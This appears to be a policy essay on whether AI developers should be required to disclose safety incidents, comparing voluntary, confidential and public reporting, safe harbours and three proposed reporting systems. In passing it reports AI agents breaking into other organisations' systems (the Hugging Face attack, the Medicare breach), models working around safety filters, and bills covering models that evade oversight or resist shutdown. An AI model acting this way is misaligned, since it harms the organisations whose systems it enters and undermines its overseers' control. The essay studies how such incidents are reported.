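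Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would share information as freely as the aviation industry does, because the developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to reveal details of their models and training data. Labour unions help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but hardly any AI workers belong to a union. Yet OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to find its own incidents, although no formal system called for a search.

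A reporting system for AI would also have to cover more kinds of harm. Aviation incidents mostly involve people who work in aviation, but a doctor, a teacher or a bank may be the first to notice a chatbot's bad advice. Wei and Heim compare this to pesticides, where farm workers, poison control centres, laboratories and hospitals each hold part of the information.

According to Wei and Heim, AI incidents still had no agreed definition in July 2025. The American agencies have since defined control incidents, but their definition is voluntary and much broader than the states' "critical safety incident". NHTSA had an easier task because a company can usually tell whether a car has crashed and whether its automation was on. AI incidents can be harder to recognize, since an agent that fills in a form on a real website may look much like one that is doing its job.

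The effect of AI reporting laws will be harder to measure than the effect of breach laws. Romanosky and colleagues studied breach laws using about 240,000 identity-theft reports a year and 45 states that adopted the laws over seven years. The AI laws in New York and Illinois take effect on the same day, a year after California's, and apply to the same few companies, which sell the same models in every state.

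## Should AI developers be compelled to disclose?

OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a duty to report incidents, and some trade groups that opposed California's law asked for changes rather than its defeat. People disagree more about which events a developer should have to disclose, who should read the reports, and what should happen to a company that admits a failure.

### Four positions

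Some opponents of new laws would leave disclosure voluntary. While New York's legislators were debating the RAISE Act, the R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, and several technology trade groups urged them to reject it. They wanted the state to encourage good industry practice, support safety research and enforce existing laws against harmful uses of AI instead. One of the groups, the Chamber of Progress, later told the governor that the bill "lacks a clear policy rationale", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Not every opponent objected to disclosure itself. The trade association CCIA (2025) asked for a veto mainly because it thought the bill would make developers liable for what other people do with their tools.

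System cards are the best evidence for the voluntary approach. Developers began publishing them without any law, and the longest ones cover many weaknesses that no legislature has asked about. A list of required contents might become a maximum, because a company's lawyers could advise it to publish only what the law requires. This hasn't happened in California so far. The state's law had been in force for almost nine months when Anthropic published its Opus 5.5 system card, which still included many unflattering results that the law did not require.

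Others want developers to report confidentially to the government. Under Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, developers would have to tell the Commerce Department if, for example, a model tried to evade human oversight or resist shutdown. The department could share these reports with intelligence agencies and the police. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, said the government needs "a reliable window" into dangerous capabilities, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. In the same article, he praised the bill for not dictating how companies innovate.

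*AI incident reporting*, which Shaffer Shane wrote for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, made a similar case to the British government. ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system* quotes its recommendation that the government should learn of new kinds of harm "not through the news". Officials can also use details that would be dangerous to publish, and a company that reports privately avoids bad publicity. But outsiders can't tell whether officials have acted on a confidential report, as surgeons found when they learned how many stapler malfunctions the FDA had on file.

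A third group wants companies to disclose more to the public. In December 2025, parents asked New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to sign the RAISE Act as the legislature had passed it. In a letter posted by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2025), they wrote that the bill would give the public "visibility into what the largest companies are doing". They feared that without the bill, companies would release unsafe systems and hide serious failures.

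California's expert working group on frontier AI made the same argument by comparing AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes the group's view that AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about their models' risks. A public warning reaches customers, researchers and possible victims even if no official passes it on. But the bill the parents supported would have sent incident reports to state officials, and hardly anyone proposes publishing every report in full.

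Most detailed proposals therefore combine mandatory and voluntary disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published its proposal in May 2026. It expects laws to require reports on some incidents, and wants legislators to define those incidents precisely. Companies would share near misses and early warnings voluntarily, because they will say less if sharing can lead to a fine or a lawsuit.

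Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had their own agreement since March 2025 to share information about flaws, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says this has already led to concrete safety improvements, but its brief does not identify any. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) said the details of how companies use the agreement were unclear.

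### Why might a developer stay silent?

A company that discloses a flaw gets bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits, while its competitors learn about the flaw without any harm to themselves. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists both disadvantages and adds that developers may be reluctant to take part in a reporting system unless they know their competitors will be equally exposed.

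Suppose five developers each find one serious flaw, and each flaw probably affects the other four companies' models too. Publishing a flaw costs the finder $6 million in lost sales and legal fees. Each of the other four gains $2 million by repairing its own model in time.

A developer that publishes alone loses 6, while each of the other four gains 2. If all five publish, each gains 8 from the others' reports and loses 6 by publishing its own, so each is 2 better off than if none had published. But a developer that stays silent while the others publish keeps the full 8. Each developer is therefore better off staying silent whatever the others do, so none of them publishes.

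The first row of this table shows that result, in millions of dollars for one developer. Each of the other rows changes one part of the scenario.

| Assumption | Publish while others are silent | Stay silent with the others | Publish with the others | Stay silent while others publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | −6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| A hidden flaw has a 40% chance of exposure, which costs 20 | −6 | −8 | 2 | 0 |
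| Customers distrust the only silent company | −6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Only companies that contribute receive the others' reports | −6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Fear of exposure can make a company publish even if its competitors don't. Suppose a company would lose 6 by publishing now and 20 if it were exposed later. A 40% chance of exposure is then an expected loss of 8, so publishing is the better choice, as it is whenever the chance is above 30%. A developer whose agents attack a company with good logs should expect exposure. A developer whose agent reads files on a government website without disrupting anything has much less to fear. Voluntary disclosure is therefore least reliable for events that only the developer can see.

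Customer trust works differently. In the third row, a company loses 5 by staying silent if it is the only one that hasn't published, because customers suspect it of hiding something. It loses only 2 by publishing once everyone does, because no single company gets all the press coverage. Each developer therefore prefers to publish if the others do and to stay silent if they don't. If all five are silent, a law could get them to publish, and afterwards they would have little reason to stop.

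Anthropic made roughly this argument in its letter supporting SB 53, warning that without the law developers might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". Anthropic was not neutral, since it already published most of what the law requires and would have to change less than some of its competitors. It is also uncertain how much customers care, since Home Depot's customers do not seem to have stopped shopping there after a very large data theft.

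The fourth row depends on withholding reports from companies that do not contribute, which is possible with a private exchange but not with a public document.

The example leaves out motives other than profit. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach, and Anthropic announced its three breaches, although the victims had apparently not traced any of these breaches to either company. The companies' managers may have feared later exposure, wanted to keep regulators' trust, or thought they owed the victims the truth.

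A small fine would not change the basic result. Even if California were certain to catch a company that stayed silent, the fine would add at most $1 million to the cost of silence, compared with a cost of $6 million for publishing. The law would matter more if customers or investors punished companies for breaking it.

### The objections to compulsion

Companies worry that disclosure will reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Business Software Alliance's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a letter from a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that published safety plans could become "a roadmap for bad actors". The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected even to the confidential summaries that developers must send to the state, because hackers or foreign governments might steal them.

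Those three groups cited California's working group in support. But in the passage they quoted, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprints, the working group begins by accepting that companies can publish general details about risks without weakening security. It advises care with specific vulnerabilities, which developers should first reveal to people who can fix them. Kolt and colleagues add that an incident report can describe the dangerous behaviour without revealing the model's architecture, training methods or data. The risk that someone will steal the reports is harder to dismiss, because preventing theft requires good security at the state office that stores them as well as a carefully drafted law.

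Opponents also predict a flood of trivial reports. Under the draft that the Business Software Alliance criticised, a company would have had to report a clerical error that briefly gave an employee access to a model's weights, even if the employee changed nothing. CalChamber called the reporting rules in an earlier California bill, SB 1047, vague and unreasonable. The Frontier Model Forum warns that too many reports could hide the serious cases, and that companies will interpret vague definitions differently.

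California's legislators gave way on much of this, but they also removed some useful reporting requirements. The August 2025 draft required reports of loss of control that damaged property, which would have given the state a stronger argument for requiring a report on Hugging Face. It also required a report the first time a model reached one of its developer's own danger thresholds. OpenAI would probably have had to tell the state, before anyone had misused GPT-6 Astra, that the model had reached the company's "critical" level for hacking.

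A regulator can limit the volume of reports without ignoring near misses. Developers could report frequent, minor events in a summary every few months, such as a model working around a safety filter inside the company. They could file a separate report each time an agent enters another organisation's system, since only a handful of such cases from 2026 are publicly known. The summaries would have to be public, or they might disappear from view as the FDA's did.

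Deadlines raise a similar difficulty. The Business Software Alliance asked whether California's 15-day deadline starts running when a company suspects an incident, reasonably believes in one or confirms it. It also complained that writing reports takes staff away from the emergency. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a deadline produces unreliable reports if it is set as though the company has already found the cause. These are good reasons to require little information at first. Moran's bill would let companies file a short initial report and add to it later, and California lets them amend their reports.

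Conflicting state rules are a weaker objection than they used to be. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) contrasts New York's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15-day one, but a company that meets the shorter deadline will usually meet the longer one. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that Hochul proposed replacing the original RAISE Act with text almost identical to California's.

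The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is an argument for one national duty to disclose rather than none. The Business Software Alliance and Anthropic prefer a national law, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors say it would avoid such a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a draft published in June that would override, for three years or longer if Congress renewed it, state rules on how developers build models. If Congress overrode state rules before a federal reporting system was ready, developers might temporarily have no duty to report.

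Hoefer points out that a candid report can also help people sue the company that wrote it. Berman and Oberfield (2025) explain in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that Hochul's changes let a developer state which parts of an incident were outside its control. This may make companies more willing to report, but it also gives them an opportunity to blame a customer or a testing partner.

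Someone who sues an American company can usually demand its internal records, so a developer that keeps a report secret may still have to hand over the evidence. Aviation has a compromise in which lawyers cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions in a suit for damages but can use the facts its investigators collected. A similar rule for AI would let engineers and investigators write frankly about causes without depriving victims of the facts.

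The most serious objection is that punishment encourages developers to hide flaws. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. In the example above, a company that never looks for its flaw avoids the cost of 6 and breaks no reporting rule. A duty to report therefore needs to come with a duty to test and keep records. Penalties should also be heavier for hiding a flaw than for having one.

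CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine, since a paperwork error might cost up to $1 million. That would be reasonable for a wrong date on a form, but if a company never sent a required report, it would turn a 15-day deadline into a 75-day one.

### Would a safe harbour excuse negligence?

A safe harbour for developers would limit the legal consequences of what they report. Kolt and colleagues recommend one as part of a compulsory system, and GovAI suggests a pilot. A fair concern is that a company could ignore warnings for months, report the resulting disaster and escape responsibility.

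The effect of a safe harbour depends on what it protects the company from. It might keep the report itself out of court, reduce the regulator's fine, or stop victims from suing. The first two mostly affect the company and the government. The third would leave victims to bear their own losses so that the company would disclose. If GM had received that protection for reporting its ignition switch in 2011, people injured because of the delay could not have recovered anything from the company.

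Environmental law has a more limited version. Since the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency has normally waived the punitive part of a fine if a company discovers a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. The agency can still take back whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeated violations, those that cause serious harm and those that somebody else finds first.

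Such conditions would distinguish fairly well between the incidents of 2026. OpenAI would not have qualified for the Hugging Face intrusion, because the victim discovered it first. OpenAI would not have qualified for the Medicare breach either. It found that breach in its own review but told the Australian government at least 29 days later, which was at least eight days too late. Anthropic announced its three breaches within nine days of finding them, so it would probably have qualified unless a regulator regarded the malicious software on 15 systems as serious harm.

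Protection alone may not persuade companies to report. Suppose that, of the 6 a company loses by publishing in the example, 4 come from lawsuits and fines and 2 from bad publicity. A safe harbour would reduce the loss to 2, but a company would still lose nothing by staying silent if nobody found out. The safe harbour would make fear of exposure more effective, though, because publishing would be the better choice whenever the chance of exposure was above 10%, instead of 30%.

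Some evidence suggests that protection and enforcement work together. In a 2008 study, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that American facilities were more likely to report their own environmental violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and also if the law gave them immunity for what they reported. This may not apply to AI, because chemical plants have had inspectors for decades and AI regulators have barely begun their work.

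Legislators could also judge whether a company was careful separately from whether it was open about its problems. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* describes a Senate proposal that would let the commerce secretary ask AI companies for evidence that they are taking precautions against harm. Under a rule like that, reporting an incident would not excuse a developer that had ignored a warning.

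### Three designs

Kolt and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, designed their system around who needs which information. The government would receive everything, including plans for training new models. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards, but not commercially sensitive details.

Only developers that contribute reports would receive them from others. In the fourth row of the example, this rule makes contributing worthwhile once the others do. In a voluntary system, developers could also pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually if they took part in good faith. In the example, a deposit of more than 6 would make staying silent cost more than reporting. But somebody would have to judge good faith, and a small company that stayed out would miss warnings that might protect its customers.

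In a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Dixon and Frase were more concerned that any single reporting channel misses incidents. They would combine compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports of events the rules don't cover, and reports from the public. They found that the two main public databases of AI incidents classified harm too differently for researchers to compare them easily, so they also wanted one national classification. They proposed an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, and suggested that AI systems might record their activity as an aircraft's flight recorder does.

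GovAI published its seven recommendations in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Developers would have to report incidents and near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. They would also have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it. Independent investigators would examine serious cases. Developers would then have to plan repairs, someone would check that the repairs were made, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry. The remaining recommendation is the pilot safe harbour.

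| | Kolt and colleagues | Dixon and Frase | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Get risk information to people who can use it | Collect complete, comparable data on harm | Find the causes of failures and prevent repeats |
| Who reports | Developers | Companies, other organisations and the public | Mainly developers |
| Near misses | Included | Main focus is on harm | Compulsory |
| Compulsory? | Could work either way | Partly | Yes |
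| Independent investigation | Experts advise; auditors may check for false reports | A new agency | Required for serious cases |
| Legal protection | Safe harbour under a compulsory system | Not among the recommendations | Pilot safe harbour |

The Medicare breach shows how these designs differ in practice. If OpenAI had taken part, the system that Kolt and colleagues describe would have alerted other developers to look for similar behaviour. The public reporting that Dixon and Frase propose would not have helped at first, because Services Australia did not know about the agent. GovAI's rules on keeping data and tracing agents might have helped Services Australia identify the agent, if somebody had noticed it.

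None of the three separately recommends telling the victim, and the American state laws don't separately require it either. Legislators would have a precedent in data-breach laws, which already require companies to tell the people affected.

### Where the sides part

According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September 2026 that both large AI developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside auditing. They agree much less about whether disclosure of near misses should be required. The Frontier Model Forum would leave it voluntary, while GovAI would make it compulsory.

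A year after the voluntary federal practices of October 2026, independent auditors could test whether voluntary reporting works by searching a sample of each developer's records for near misses. If they found 20 and the developer had already reported 15 of them, voluntary reporting would look fairly reliable. If it had reported only two, the case for compulsion would be much stronger. The auditors could also count how many of the reports contained new information, to test the prediction that a broad rule produces mostly uninformative reports.

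Supporters of confidential reporting assume that officials will act on the reports they receive, which supporters of publication doubt. Agencies could help settle this by publishing how many reports led them to warn someone, and how quickly. California's first yearly summary is due from January 2027, but the law does not require the state to say what it did with each report. Examples of attackers using published incident reports would support the case for confidential reporting, though such cases might be hard to trace.

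It will be harder to learn whether a safe harbour makes developers more candid. A rise in reports during a pilot might mean that companies had become more open, were checking more thoroughly for problems, or had agents that were misbehaving more often. Only outside audits before and during the pilot could distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the disagreement is about who should have to prove their case. Trade groups want evidence that a reporting law will help before legislators impose one, while the parents who wrote to Hochul want companies to show that they aren't hiding dangerous failures. Governor Gavin Newsom tried to satisfy both demands when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, writing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but that any regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". For AI incidents, much of that evidence is in the developers'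 own records.
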